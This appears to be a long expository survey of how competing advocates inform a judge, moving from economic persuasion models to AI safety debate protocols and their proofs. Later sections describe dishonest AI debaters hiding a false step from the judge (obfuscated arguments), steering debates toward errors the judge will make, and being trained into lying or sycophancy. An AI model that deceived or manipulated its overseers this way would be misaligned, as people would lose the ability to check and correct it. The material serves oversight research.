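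The developer in the earlier example accepts any patch that she expects to have passed at least 5 of 10 tests, so she accepts every patch if all the proposers keep quiet. If an opponent is trying to get patches rejected and can prove how many tests each one passed, it will speak up whenever the number is below 5. The developer then accepts exactly the patches she should, even without considering why a proposer might stay silent.

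Milgrom and Roberts conclude that competition can reduce or even eliminate the judge's need for prior knowledge and strategic sophistication if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, or if the judge is trying to advance the parties' welfare. A sophisticated judge who knows the parties' preferences and the relevant variables may not need competition, because she can treat silence as an admission.

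In other settings, competition alone doesn't protect an unsophisticated judge. Suppose two vendors each offer the developer a patch, and both patches rely on a library with a serious fault. Either vendor could prove the fault, but the developer would then buy neither patch. Both vendors therefore gain from silence, even though they are competing for the sale, and a trusting developer buys a faulty patch. A more suspicious developer wonders why neither vendor has proved that the library is sound, and buys nothing. Milgrom and Roberts describe settings of this kind, where competition is enough only when combined with sophisticated scepticism.

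A debate between two fixed answers has a similar weakness if both answers are wrong. Neither advocate gains by proving that the right answer is missing, and the judge may have no way to reject both. Two copies of one model may also share a mistaken belief, and then neither can correct the other.

### Paying people to look

The models so far assume that advocates get their evidence without effort. In *Advocates*, Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) studied what happens when gathering evidence takes effort, and found that hiring two advocates with opposed interests works better than hiring one unbiased agent.

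An invented example shows how this can happen. A developer can release a patch to everyone, reject it, or release it to a small trial group. She chooses the trial when she has no evidence or when the evidence on the two sides cancels out. Evidence for a full release and evidence for rejection each exist half the time, independently of each other. Searching for either takes effort, and a search always finds evidence that exists. The developer can't observe how hard anyone searched, so she has to base pay on her final decision.

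Suppose she hires a neutral investigator and pays him a bonus whenever his findings move her away from the trial. If he searches on one side only, he has a 50% chance of the bonus. If he commits to searching on both sides, his chance is still 50%, because he finds evidence on both sides a quarter of the time and on neither side another quarter. The second search takes effort and earns him nothing. He does better to search on one side and try the other only if he finds nothing, but then he never looks for evidence that might outweigh what he has found. If the developer instead pays him when she chooses the trial, he can collect the bonus by doing nothing.

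Now suppose the developer hires two advocates and offers one a bonus for a full release and the other a bonus for a rejection. Each wins its bonus only if it finds evidence and the other does not, which happens 25% of the time when both search. A bonus of four times the cost of a search is therefore just enough to make both search. The developer always sees both sides, and on average pays exactly what the two searches cost.

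This example depends on the developer paying for decisions. If the developer could pay for each piece of evidence, it could reward a neutral investigator for both searches. But the general case for advocates may depend less on this assumption. *Partisan Advocates* extends the theory to contracts that reward the information itself, and still finds that partisan agents cost less to hire than impartial ones.

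Advocates can also have an advantage when nobody has to be paid to search. *Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2011) describes a related result that Shin obtained in 1998. Shin compared two advocates, each with an independent chance to learn something, with one unbiased investigator who has a single chance.

Suppose that 50 of 100 defendants are guilty. The prosecutor uncovers the truth in 80% of cases, the defence in 40% and a neutral investigator in 60%. The investigator reports whatever he finds, which leaves 20 guilty and 20 innocent defendants unresolved, so the judge gets 20 of them wrong. The advocates report only what helps them. The prosecutor proves the guilt of 40 defendants and the defence proves the innocence of 20, leaving 10 guilty and 30 innocent. The judge acquits all 40 and makes 10 mistakes. She can infer more from the prosecutor's silence than from the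 defence's, because the prosecutor usually finds proof of guilt if there is any, so she places the burden of proof on him.

The judge gains here because the advocates are unequal and she knows which is better at finding evidence. If both uncovered the truth 60% of the time, she would make 20 mistakes, the same as with the investigator. If she wrongly believed the defence was better at searching, she would convict all 40 unresolved defendants and make 30 mistakes. The comparison also gives the advocates two searches to the investigator's one. A neutral investigator with both teams would miss the truth in only 12 cases, and the judge would make 6 mistakes. Adversaries waste evidence because each withholds half of what it might learn.

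*A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) shows that, under some conditions, senders who must pay to disclose verifiable information disclose less when they expect others to disclose more. Adding a sender can then leave the receiver worse off. When senders instead pay to conceal or falsify information, they can reveal more when they expect others to reveal more.

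### When another advocate reveals more

Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor designed an investigation that led the judge to convict 30 innocent defendants along with the 30 guilty ones. Suppose a defence lawyer has the same power to order tests. She orders one that separates the 30 innocent defendants from the 30 guilty ones. The prosecutor can't cancel her test, so the judge convicts only the 30 guilty defendants.

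Gentzkow and Kamenica generalise this to a model in which several senders simultaneously choose what to investigate and a receiver sees all the results. Each sender can add to what the others reveal but cannot remove any of it. They call a receiver's belief "unimprovable" for a sender if no further investigation from that belief would raise the sender's expected payoff. They prove that, with two or more senders, a pattern of final beliefs can occur in an equilibrium where senders don't randomise if and only if every belief in it is unimprovable for every sender.

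In court, the prosecutor wins if the judge thinks guilt is at least 50% likely, so the beliefs that are unimprovable for him are 0% and everything from 50% up. For the defence lawyer, they are 100% and everything below 50%. Only 0% and 100% are unimprovable for both, so the judge always ends up certain of the truth.

The result depends on how the advocates are rewarded. Suppose each advocate's reward is the probability that the judge assigns to its side, rather than a prize for winning the verdict. On average, the judge's belief after an investigation must equal her belief before it, so no investigation changes either advocate's expected reward, and revealing nothing is an equilibrium. Gentzkow and Kamenica guarantee full revelation in zero-sum games only when payoffs are sufficiently nonlinear in the judge's belief, as they are when a verdict flips at 50%.

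More generally, they find that adding senders, making their preferences less aligned or stopping them from colluding never makes the set of equilibrium outcomes less informative. But outcomes with more competition may reveal different things from those with less, so that the two can't be ranked by how informative they are, and the receiver can then end up strictly worse off.

Gentzkow and Kamenica define collusion as choosing what to reveal so as to maximise the senders' total payoff. Two strictly opposed advocates can't increase their total by hiding facts, since one gains what the other loses. But if they are equally able and searching takes effort, both can gain by agreeing not to search, because each keeps the same chance of winning with less work.

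Gentzkow and Kamenica say that their main findings need all four of the following assumptions. Senders can run any investigation at no cost. They can make their results depend on each other's in any way they like, which is how the defence lawyer could aim her test at exactly the people the prosecutor had incriminated. They have no private information at the start. The receiver can process everything she hears without effort, so no sender can drown out another with useless messages. Real debates also proceed in turns, and Gentzkow and Kamenica cite work by Li and Norman showing that adding a sender can reduce the information revealed when senders move one after another.

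### Rules for choosing the winner

A judge with limited time can't hear everything, but she can choose how to decide from what she does hear. In 2001 the economists Glazer and Rubinstein used this problem to explain why a fact should carry a different weight when offered as a counterargument than when offered first.

In one example, a developer compares patches A and B on speed, memory use, readability, test coverage and compatibility. Each patch is equally likely to be better on each quality, and she wants the one that is better on most of them. She has time to check only one claim from each side. A's advocate speaks first and proves that A is better on one quality, and then B's advocate replies.

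If the developer lets any true reply defeat the opening claim, B wins unless A is better on everything, which is the wrong verdict in 15 of the 32 possible cases. If she ignores replies, A wins unless B is better on everything, and she is again wrong in 15 cases. She does much better if she announces in advance which replies count:

| A's advocate proves that A is better on | B wins only by proving that B is better on |
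|---|---|
| Speed | Memory use |
| Memory use | Readability or compatibility |
| Readability | Test coverage |
| Test coverage | Speed or compatibility |
| Compatibility | Speed or readability |

With this rule she is wrong in only 3 of the 32 cases. The weight she gives a counterargument depends partly on which stronger counterarguments the advocate did not make. Suppose A's advocate opens with speed, and B's advocate replies that B is more compatible. The reply is true, but the developer rejects it because B's advocate would have cited memory use if it could. She infers that A is better on memory use too, which puts A ahead by two qualities to one. If A's advocate had opened with memory use, the same fact about compatibility would have won the debate for B.

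Heckett and Conitzer (2025), in *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate*, formalize the general problem. An unknown scenario *s*, drawn from a probability distribution the judge knows, determines which arguments each advocate can make. Before the debate, the judge commits to a rule M(a₁, a₂), which gives the probability that advocate 1 wins given arguments a₁ and a₂. Each advocate then picks the available argument that gives it the best chance of winning. In the version most relevant here, the judge wants to identify the advocate in the stronger position, and a rule's error is the probability that the other one wins.

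In the running example, a politician wants to know whether raising the minimum wage has usually helped or harmed productivity. Of 40 past increases, 32 support one side and 8 the other, but she doesn't know which side has the 32. She has time to check four cases from each of two biased economists. Both can easily supply four, so she learns nothing from the fact that they do. But the economist with 32 cases has many more sets of four to choose from, and she can design a rule that measures how much choice each economist has.

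One such rule randomly ranks every submission either economist could make, publishes the ranking and declares whoever submits the higher-ranked one the winner. If the economist who should win has *m* possible submissions and the other has *n*, the wrong one wins with probability n/(m + n). If the politician asked each for a single case, they would have 32 and 8 possible submissions, so the error rate would be 8/40, or 20%. There are 35,960 ways to choose four cases from 32 but only 70 ways to choose four from 8, so asking for four cuts the error rate to about 0.2%. The rule works even though the ranking has nothing to do with wages, because the economist with more possible submissions is more likely to have the highest-ranked one.

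A second rule does even better if the economists know each other's options. The politician "highlights" a random selection of possible submissions, requires the economists to use highlighted ones where they can, and decides in advance by coin toss which would win each possible pairing. If the weaker economist has one highlighted option and the stronger has ten, the chance that none of the ten beats it is 1 in 1,024. In the wage example, Heckett and Conitzer show that some rule of this type errs at most 0.0035% of the time. They also prove that no method can do much better in general than the random ranking when the advocates can't see each other's options. Finally, they show that deciding whether a given game has an error-free rule is NP-complete, so no efficient method is known for solving every case.

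These rules reach the right answer only if that answer has more arguments on its side. Suppose that 60% of the arguments for the right answer pass the judge's checks, as do 30% of those for a wrong one. If each advocate searches 100 arguments, the advocate of the right answer finds about 60 that pass and its opponent finds about 30. The random ranking then errs a third of the time if the judge asks for one argument, and 5% of the time if she asks for four. But if the advocate of the wrong answer searches 400 arguments, it finds about 120 that pass, and the error rates rise to 67% and 94%. Asking for more arguments makes the rule more likely to favor the advocate that has more of them, even when that advocate is wrong.

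Training could produce a similar imbalance. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, Cheng and You (2025) found that reinforcement learning made even a small language model significantly more persuasive to a model playing the receiver. A judge who wants to learn something about the truth from the number or quality of arguments therefore has reason to give both advocates the same training and number of attempts.

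### Advisers who compete for approval

None of these rules helps if the advocates can't prove anything. In that case, a lone advocate rewarded only for winning tells the judge nothing, but two advocates can tell her a good deal if one of them knows the answer and she knows a little herself. *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (Hörner and Onuchic, 2026) shows this in a model it applies to people comparing two chatbots' answers.

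The right answer is a number between −1 and 1, with all values equally likely. One speaker, the expert, knows the answer, while the other, the quack, knows nothing about it. Both want only to be chosen, and the judge wants to choose the expert. She has a private estimate of the answer that is off by at most *e*, so a speaker's number must be wrong if it is further than *e* from her estimate.

In the equilibrium that is best for the judge, the expert tells the truth and the quack picks a number at random from the whole range. The judge knows who the expert is if only one number is consistent with her estimate, but if both are, each speaker is equally likely to be the expert. With e = 0.3, she is certain of the answer 73% of the time and chooses the quack 13.5% of the time. Hörner and Onuchic prove that she can't do better by committing to another rule or holding a more elaborate debate.

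How she breaks ties is crucial. If she tossed a coin, the quack would do best to name numbers near the middle, because these are more often consistent with her estimate. Hörner and Onuchic interpret this as sycophancy, where a chatbot gives the answer its user is already inclined to accept. The judge can remove this incentive by tending to choose the more extreme number when both are consistent. This doesn't make her less accurate, since the two are equally likely to be right. A judge who instead gives surprising answers less weight in such cases encourages pandering.

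The expert wants to win as much as the quack does, but this incentive doesn't make it less truthful. In the basic model, only the quack, who doesn't know the truth, gives false answers. Hörner and Onuchic find that the expert still reports honestly when both speakers have imperfect information, as long as the less informed one sees only a degraded version of what the other sees.

The model doesn't cover a debate in which an advocate knows the truth and has to defend a falsehood. If the advocate can choose which falsehood to defend, it can pick one close to the truth. With e = 0.3, a false answer 0.06 away from a correct answer in the middle of the range is consistent with the judge's estimate 90% of the time. If she has no other way to tell the two answers apart, she chooses the wrong one about 45% of the time.

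### When both sides accept the facts

Even a judge who has all the facts may have to decide what they mean. In 2021, Schwartzstein and Sunderam modelled persuaders who offer interpretations instead of evidence. The listener in their model adopts the interpretation that makes the known facts most probable, so a false interpretation can win if it fits those facts better than the true one.

Suppose a program crashed on four of the last ten days, and both advocates accept the records. The true cause is a faulty power supply that crashes the program on any given day with probability 0.4, so the probability of this exact sequence of crashes is 0.4⁴ × 0.6⁶, or about 0.0012. The opponent of the patch finds in the logs that users uploaded more than 1,000 files on only those four days. It claims that the patch always crashes the program above 1,000 files and never below, which would have made the sequence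 certain. A judge who compares the two explanations by how well they fit the records prefers the false one by a factor of about 840.

The mistake is to ignore how the opponent found its account. There are 1,024 possible patterns of crashes over ten days, and one can imagine a rule that predicts each pattern perfectly. Suppose the judge began with even odds between the power supply and some such rule, and divided the second half of her belief evenly among the 1,024 patterns. Each rule's share would then be tiny, and after seeing the crashes she should still think the power supply slightly more likely, at about 55%. The advocate's search for a rule matters for the same reason as its search for evidence. If the logs record 700 unrelated features of each day, each present or absent at random, there is about an even chance that at least one of them matches the crashes exactly.

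Competition doesn't necessarily correct this. A dishonest advocate can keep adjusting a false account until it fits perfectly, but an honest one can't improve the fit of the true account. If the judge goes by fit alone, a second dishonest advocate would only give her another well-fitting story. But the honest advocate can explain how many stories the opponent had to choose from. The honest advocate can also ask the judge to upload 1,001 files the next day and to repeat the test if the program crashes, since the power supply would cause a crash on 40% of days anyway.

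## Debate protocols with mathematical guarantees

A judge who asks for 1,001 files to be uploaded can settle the dispute by running a test instead of choosing between two stories. Computer scientists have tried to design debates that always end this way, with the disagreement narrowed to something the judge can check herself. Their methods come from the study of interactive proofs, in which a weak but careful verifier questions a powerful prover she does not trust. These researchers have proved that, under certain assumptions, the advocate with the right answer can win whatever the other one says.

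### A disputed sum

Suppose a patched program ran on 1,024 test machines, and each machine's log records how many times the program crashed. The proposer says there were 2,000 crashes in total. The opponent disagrees, and the developer has time to read only one log.

She asks the proposer to split its total into two figures, one for each half of the machines. The proposer loses at once if the figures do not add up to 2,000. The opponent then names the half it disputes, and the proposer splits that half's figure in the same way. Each round halves the number of machines in dispute, so only one is left after ten rounds. The developer reads that machine's log, and the proposer wins if it matches the proposer's figure. Otherwise, the opponent wins.

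Suppose there were really 2,060 crashes. The debate might run as follows:

| Round | Machines in dispute | Proposer's figures for the two halves | True figures | Half the opponent disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 1,024 | 1,000 and 1,000 | 1,000 and 1,060 | Second |
| 2 | 513 to 1,024 | 480 and 520 | 510 and 550 | First |
| 3 | 513 to 768 | 240 and 240 | 240 and 270 | Second |
| 10 | 701 and 702 | 2 and 1 | 2 and 4 | Second |

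The developer opens the log for machine 702, finds four crashes where the proposer claimed one, and rejects the total.

An opponent that knows the true figures can always win against a false total. If two figures add up to a wrong total, at least one of them must be wrong, so the opponent always has a false half to dispute. If the total is right, the proposer can give true figures in every round, and the last log will match the proposer's figure whichever halves the opponent picks. The developer only has to add ten pairs of numbers and read one log. A debate about a million machines would take twenty rounds.

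The method depends heavily on what the opponent knows. If the proposer misreports a single log, a developer who reads one log at random has a 1 in 1,024 chance of finding the error. An opponent that picks halves at random has the same chance, because it must pick the half containing the error ten times in a row.

### What optimal debate can decide

Irving and colleagues describe the same procedure for counting the prime numbers below some very large number. At the end, the judge checks whether one number is prime. They also prove, much more generally, that for any problem in the class PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge for which optimal play in a debate with polynomially many statements gives the right answer.

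A problem here means a family of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the first player can force a win from a given position in a game of Go with a limited number of turns. A judge runs in polynomial time if the number of steps she needs grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as its square or cube. PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve using memory that grows no faster than such a power, however long it takes. Play is optimal if each advocate always makes the best statement available, allowing for every possible reply.

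A computation that uses little memory can still take an extremely long time. A machine whose state fits into 100 bits can pass through 2^100 states before it repeats. At a billion steps a second, that would take about 40 trillion years. But in about 100 rounds, two advocates can settle what the machine will do. The proposer states what the machine's memory contains halfway through the computation. If the proposer's final answer is false, the machine either does not get from the start to that midpoint or does not get from the midpoint to the claimed end. The opponent picks the false half, and they repeat the process on that half until they disagree about a single step, which the judge checks.

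The published proof is shorter, because it starts from a known fact about PSPACE. Any question *q* in the class has the answer yes exactly when the following formula is true for a suitable judge H:

∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ ∀x₃ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, x₃, …) = 1

In words, there is an opening statement x₀ such that, for every reply x₁, there is a further statement x₂, and so on, after which the judge says yes. The advocate for "yes" chooses x₀, x₂ and the other even-numbered statements, and its opponent chooses the rest. So the formula is true exactly when the advocate for "yes" can force a win.

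For purely mathematical questions, the judge may need only one debater. In 1992 Shamir proved that a polynomial-time verifier can check any problem in PSPACE by questioning a single all-powerful prover. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) explain in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that this theorem applies to tasks with precise mathematical definitions, but fails when some steps depend on human judgement, which one can consult but cannot write down as a formula. The opponent still matters for supervising AI because debate works even when a task includes such steps.

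There are exceptions. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) studies single-advocate protocols for computations that consult human judgement. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) report in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* that these protocols work if the final answer would stay the same despite errors in a small fraction of the judgements, or if the judgements follow a special algebraic pattern.

### Questioning copies of an advocate

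Halving works for the crash logs because both advocates mean the same thing by "machine 702", but ordinary language is often less precise. Suppose the proposer argues that the patch is safe because only trusted users can upload files, and the company has vetted all trusted users. If "trusted users" means staff, the company has vetted them, but other people can upload files too. If it means everyone with an account, nobody else can upload files, but the company has not vetted them all. The argument fails on either meaning, but when the opponent attacks one premise, the proposer can switch to the meaning that makes that premise true.

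In 2020 Barnes and Christiano added cross-examination to debate to prevent this kind of evasion. The opponent can question separate copies of the proposer that cannot communicate with each other. It asks a copy that has seen only the start of the debate what "trusted users" means. That copy has no information about which premise the opponent will attack, so it cannot tailor its definition to protect that premise. If it answers "staff", the opponent attacks the claim that only trusted users can upload files. If several copies give different definitions, the opponent shows the judge the contradiction. This is easy to arrange with language models by asking the same model again with the later messages removed.

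Cross-examination extends what optimal debate can decide from PSPACE to NEXP, a class of problems that computer scientists believe is larger. Every yes answer in NEXP has a proof that a computer could check, but the proof may be exponentially long. Nobody could write out a proof of 2^100 lines, but the opponent can ask separate copies of the proposer what particular lines contain, so the proposer's answers have to be consistent with a single complete proof.

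In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' version, the judge also does not have to read the whole transcript, which shortens the crash debate to one round. The proposer writes down a running total after each of the 1,024 machines, ending at 2,000. The opponent points to one line where the total goes wrong. The developer reads that line, the line before it and that machine's log, and checks whether the total rose by the number of crashes in the log.

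### Reducing the honest advocate's work

The PSPACE theorem assumes that both advocates have unlimited computing power. In the debate about 2^100 steps, the honest advocate has to know what the memory contains at step 2^99, and it may have no way to find out except by running the machine for trillions of years. A real model can't do that, so the theorem's guarantee that honesty wins is little help to it.

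In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' doubly-efficient debate, the honest advocate must be able to win with little more work than it takes to solve the problem, even if the dishonest one has unlimited computing power. If the computation takes T steps, the honest advocate needs a number of steps proportional to T × log T. If human judgements never vary, the judge consults a human at most once, however large T is, and only if the disputed step is itself a matter of human judgement.

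"Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate" gives the example of a model that drafts a legal contract. A misplaced comma can cost millions, so the developer wants to know that every passage is right, but cannot pay lawyers to read every draft in full. In a doubly-efficient debate, the lawyers read a small, fixed number of sentences however long the contract is, because the opposing model directs them to the passage it says is wrong.

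The method covers fewer problems than the PSPACE theorem because the proposer must be able to write out its reasoning in full, and a human with enough time must be able to check every step. Some true answers may have no written reasoning that a human could check this way.

A second theorem allows for variation in human judgements. Suppose a model is reviewing studies of whether caffeine helps college students learn. Whenever a step calls for judgement, the proposer states the probability that a human would say yes, such as a 3/4 chance that a human would find a clear flaw in a particular study. The two advocates then jointly generate a random number that neither can control, and use it to choose the answer the review will assume, with "yes" having the stated probability. If the opponent disputes that probability, it stops the debate and human raters consider that one study. The proposer wins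 if the share of raters who see a flaw is close enough to 3/4.

The honest advocate wins at least 60% of such debates. A majority vote over 101 independent debates could raise this to about 98%. Tiny errors in the stated probabilities can add up over a long computation, so the theorem requires that if every judgement's probability changes by some small amount, the probability of the final answer changes by at most K times that amount. The number of ratings the judge needs grows with K² but not with the length of the computation.

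That number stays constant as the task grows, but it can still be more than a developer is able to collect. With K = 1, the judge in the published protocol rejects a stated probability that differs from the raters' by as little as 1/600. By the paper's formula, she needs about 20 million ratings of the disputed question to do this reliably. Brown-Cohen and colleagues have also written a computer-checked version of the proof, which uses different constants.

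### How little the judge has to read

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) defines a question's debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits (zeros and ones) a judge must inspect, across the input and the transcript, to be sure of deciding correctly when the honest advocate plays well.

Their main method resembles the debate about running totals. It represents the calculation as a circuit of *s* simple gates, each of which combines two bits into one. The proposer writes down the output of every gate, and the opponent points to one gate whose output is wrong. The judge reads the location of that gate, which takes log₂ s bits, then its output and two inputs. She therefore needs at most log₂ s + 3 bits, or 23 bits for a circuit of a million gates.

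The judge must also inspect at least about log₂ *n* bits if the right answer can depend on any of *n* input bits. If she inspects ℓ bits one at a time, choosing each based on what she has already seen, there are fewer than 2^ℓ different places she might look, and these must include all *n* input bits. Choosing at random where to look lowers the minimum by at most about three bits.

From these two results, Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that a judge who reads a number of bits proportional to log n can decide exactly the same questions as a debate of polynomial length in which the judge also has a fixed reference table for each input length. So if a debate can settle a question with a reasonable amount of reading, another debate can settle it with the judge reading very little.

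They give the example of a million-bit input, for which they say the judge needs only around 20 queries however complex the problem is. That is close to the minimum, but the number their method guarantees rises slowly with complexity. A calculation that needs a trillion gates would take up to 43 queries.

These numbers measure only how much the judge reads. The proposer still has to write out a trillion gates, and the theorem assumes that both advocates have unlimited computing power. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether the judge could read so little if the advocates were less powerful. Reading a bit is also much easier than deciding whether a study has a methodological flaw.

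### One advocate and a fixed standard

Without an opponent to point out flaws in an argument, the judge has to look for them herself. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* sets out a way to do this with a bounded risk of error. The judge chooses what to check, and the model supplies the details. Each passed check counts as evidence, and she accepts the claim when the evidence reaches a threshold fixed in advance. She rejects it if any check fails or if she runs out of time. She may ask the model for clarification, but its explanations do not count as evidence.

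Each check must have a known chance of exposing a false claim, however the model answers. If a conference schedule breaks any of its J requirements, an organiser who checks one requirement at random has at least a 1/J chance of catching the error. For some claims, a random check does much better. To test a claimed product of two large matrices (tables of numbers), one can multiply both sides by a random column of zeros and ones and compare the results. This exposes a false product at least half the time and takes far less work than multiplying the matrices.

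The user can also make mistakes, so each additional check makes her more likely to reject a true claim. Suppose that, allowing for her mistakes, a false product passes each check at most 52% of the time and a true one passes 98% of the time. If she requires five passes, she accepts at most 4% of false products and about 90% of true ones. If she requires twenty, she accepts almost no false products but rejects a third of the true ones.

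The bound holds even for an advocate that knows the method and has unlimited computing power, because the advocate makes its claim before the user picks a check at random. Writing arguments specifically to pass the judge's test can defeat a strict standard, but it doesn't help here.

But random checks are inefficient if the error may be in only one place. To have a 95% chance of finding one misreported crash log out of 1,024, the developer would have to read 973 of them. With a well-informed opponent in the halving debate, the developer has to read only one.

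### What the advocates' words are worth

These protocols are designed so that the judge gives full weight to what she can check and none to anything else. The proposer may say that it counted the crashes twice, and the opponent may accuse it of lying, but neither statement affects the verdict. The proposer's figures matter only because they commit it to something the developer can test.

The developer can be sure of what the last log shows, but she still has to infer from it whether the total is right. If the proposer's figure doesn't match the log, she can conclude that the total is wrong without knowing anything about the opponent, assuming that a proposer with the right total never misstates a part of it. If the figure does match, her conclusion depends on how good the opponent is at finding errors.

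Suppose that only one of the two halves is false in each round, and that the opponent picks it with some fixed probability. If it ever picks the true half, the proposer can give true figures from then on and pass the final check. The value of a match is then:

| Chance that the opponent picks the false half in a round | False totals the debate exposes | Likelihood ratio of a match for "the total is right" |
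|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | Unlimited |
| 99% | 90% | 10 |
| 95% | 60% | 2.5 |
| 80% | 11% | 1.1 |
| 50% | 0.1% | 1.001 |

An opponent that is right 95% of the time must be right ten times in a row to expose a false total, so about 40% of false totals survive. A developer who trusts the protocol because of the theorem would treat a match as proof, but a match is only 2.5 times as likely when the total is true as when it is false. She can ignore the advocates' rhetoric, but she still has to consider how able they are. Before relying on a match, she could test the opponent on totals she has falsified herself.

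With the single advocate, the judge has to assess only her own ability. A correct matrix product is at least 23 times as likely as an incorrect one to pass all five checks, since 90% of correct products and at most 4% of incorrect ones pass them.

### What the proofs assume

The table shows what happens when an opponent does not argue optimally. The difficulty is greatest when the dishonest advocate can build an argument whose false step nobody can find, which researchers call the obfuscated arguments problem. Two later designs, prover-estimator debate and the protocol of Li and colleagues, avoid this problem for claims that do not depend too heavily on any single part.

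The theorems also hold only if the judge is reliable. If the developer misreads one of the 1,024 logs, a dishonest opponent who knows which one can steer the debate to that log every time and get a correct total rejected. Brown-Cohen and colleagues allow for judgements that vary at random but leave open what happens when the judge is consistently wrong about some questions. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) cites Irving and Askell's 2019 argument that debate helps judges only once they reach some minimum level of ability. Only experiments with people can show whether human judges reach that level.

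A judge may also have to rule on a step whose terms she does not understand. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate about a proof thousands of pages long, in a field of mathematics the judge has never studied. One advocate says that the first mistake is in Lemma 23.8, and having committed to that location, it cannot move its objection elsewhere. By the end, both advocates accept three statements full of unfamiliar terms and disagree only about whether a fourth follows from them. The judge can check this by logic alone, without knowing what the terms mean. But Irving and colleagues expect the example to make readers uneasy, and they ask whether people are good at such checks.

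Finally, the question has to split into parts whose answers the judge can combine. A crash count can be split this way because everyone agrees on how to add the parts. It is less clear how to split a claim that a patch follows good programming practice, or one that rests on several weak pieces of evidence. Irving and colleagues say that debate works perfectly when considerations combine through a simple operation like addition, but that they do not know whether it gives the right result in general.

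Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, raise a broader doubt about using complexity theory here. They think AI systems are unlikely to outdo people by solving the hardest computational problems, because even very advanced computers probably can't solve them efficiently. They expect the advantage to come mostly from what the systems have learned about the world. A model that has seen millions of patches might recognise an unsafe one from experience without having a chain of small steps to show the judge.

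### Whether training finds the honest strategy

Even if all these assumptions hold, the theorems guarantee only that a winning honest strategy exists. A model still has to learn it. Suppose that, in the debate about crash logs, one log is misreported and an untrained opponent picks halves at random. The opponent wins about one debate in a thousand, so training seldom has a success to reinforce. The proposer wins almost every debate with a false total, so training reinforces giving false totals.

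Training might also reach the honest strategy and then lose it. Irving and colleagues describe a cycle in which both models learn to be honest, forget how to expose lies because they no longer encounter any, and then lose to a model that starts lying again. Having models debate opponents from earlier in training sometimes prevents such cycles, but is not guaranteed to.

Lechner and colleagues model the learning problem directly. Two debaters face a series of questions. For each, the proposer gives an answer, both sides argue, and the judge announces a verdict. The debaters never see the right answer. They also do not know at first how the judge decides, only that she is one of a known set of possible judges. The measure of success is how many wrong answers the proposer gives over time.

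There is a proof that in some cases debaters who oppose each other can never learn to answer correctly, whereas debaters who cooperate can do so after a fixed number of mistakes. Cooperating debaters can choose their arguments to learn as much as possible from each verdict about how the judge decides, which debaters who want to win have no reason to do.

This model doesn't show that developers should reward cooperation. Its cooperating debaters share the goal of giving as few wrong answers as possible, which a developer cannot reward directly because she does not know which answers are wrong. Rewarding mere agreement would bring back the risk that both debaters will tell the same lie.

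Lechner and colleagues also examine judges who sometimes give the wrong verdict. For any constant d greater than 1, they construct a learning problem in which the best debaters make d mistakes if every verdict is right. If k verdicts are wrong, the number of mistakes is at least proportional to d × k. A learner that is given the answers directly, with k of them wrong, can keep its mistakes to roughly k plus an amount that grows more slowly. Its error rate therefore approaches that of its teacher, while the error rate of a model trained through debate may stay well above the judge's, however long training continues.

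## Arguments a judge cannot check and errors a judge repeats

In the debate about crash logs, an opponent that picks halves at random almost never exposes a false total. A dishonest proposer can force even an able opponent to guess like this by building an argument whose false step nobody can find. Even when the debate brings the judge to the false step, she may misjudge it, and an advocate that can predict her mistakes will steer the debate towards them.

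### A false step that nobody can find

Suppose a proposer claims that a 617-digit number is prime. It divides the possible divisors into 1,000 ranges and claims that none contains a divisor. A standard test quickly shows the opponent that the number is not prime, so at least one of the 1,000 claims must be false. But the test does not reveal a divisor, and no known method could find one in a reasonable time. The opponent must pick a range more or less at random. The proposer then divides that range into smaller ones, and the debate almost certainly ends with a number that isn't a divisor.

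In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano described the obfuscated arguments problem. In debates they ran between people about physics questions, the dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. As far as they could tell, this was possible for every physics question they studied.

They also give a general recipe. Suppose the proposer has to defend the false claim that an unsafe patch is safe. It picks a statement that is hard to settle and about as likely to be true as false, such as "the program always closes one file before opening the next". It asserts this and also "if the program does so, the patch is safe". Exactly one of these assertions is false. If the program does close its files in this order, the "if" statement is false, because the patch is unsafe. If it doesn't, the statement about closing files is false, and the "if"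 statement is true, because in logic an "if" statement counts as true when its condition fails. The proposer can then split each assertion into two in the same way. After ten rounds there are 1,024 statements, one of them is false, and neither side can tell which.

The judge can't reject every argument that looks like this, because true claims often need long arguments too. Barnes and Christiano sketched honest arguments that contained about 30 statements before they were half finished. If all 30 must hold, a dishonest opponent can claim that each is 96% likely to be true. If the statements are also independent, the argument then has only a 29% chance of being right. To reject that estimate, the judge has to know that each statement is almost certain, and Barnes and Christiano think it is probably unreasonable to expect her to be that confident.

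Two simple rules for handling such arguments fail. Suppose 50 of 100 patches are safe, and the proposer supports every patch with a 1,000-step argument. Each argument for an unsafe patch contains one false step that nobody can locate. In every debate, the opponent says the argument has an error somewhere, and the judge checks ten steps at random.

If she accepts every argument in which she finds no error, she accepts all 50 safe patches and, on average, 49.5 of the unsafe ones. Passing her check therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1/0.99, or about 1.01, in favor of the patch being safe. In training, this rule rewards obfuscation, because the proposer wins 99% of its debates about unsafe patches. If she rejects every argument that the opponent disputes, she rejects all 50 safe patches along with the unsafe ones. The opponent can then win every debate by repeating one sentence, and the proposer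 learns to avoid claims that need long arguments.

The judge could do better if she knew that the opponent would have found any error. In the prime number example, the honest side can explain that an expert could find a mistake in the short proof behind the test, whereas nobody can search all the possible divisors, so Barnes and Christiano doubt that this example would defeat a debate. But they expect that a physicist who distrusts an argument because of long experience with similar problems would find it hard to justify that distrust to a judge.

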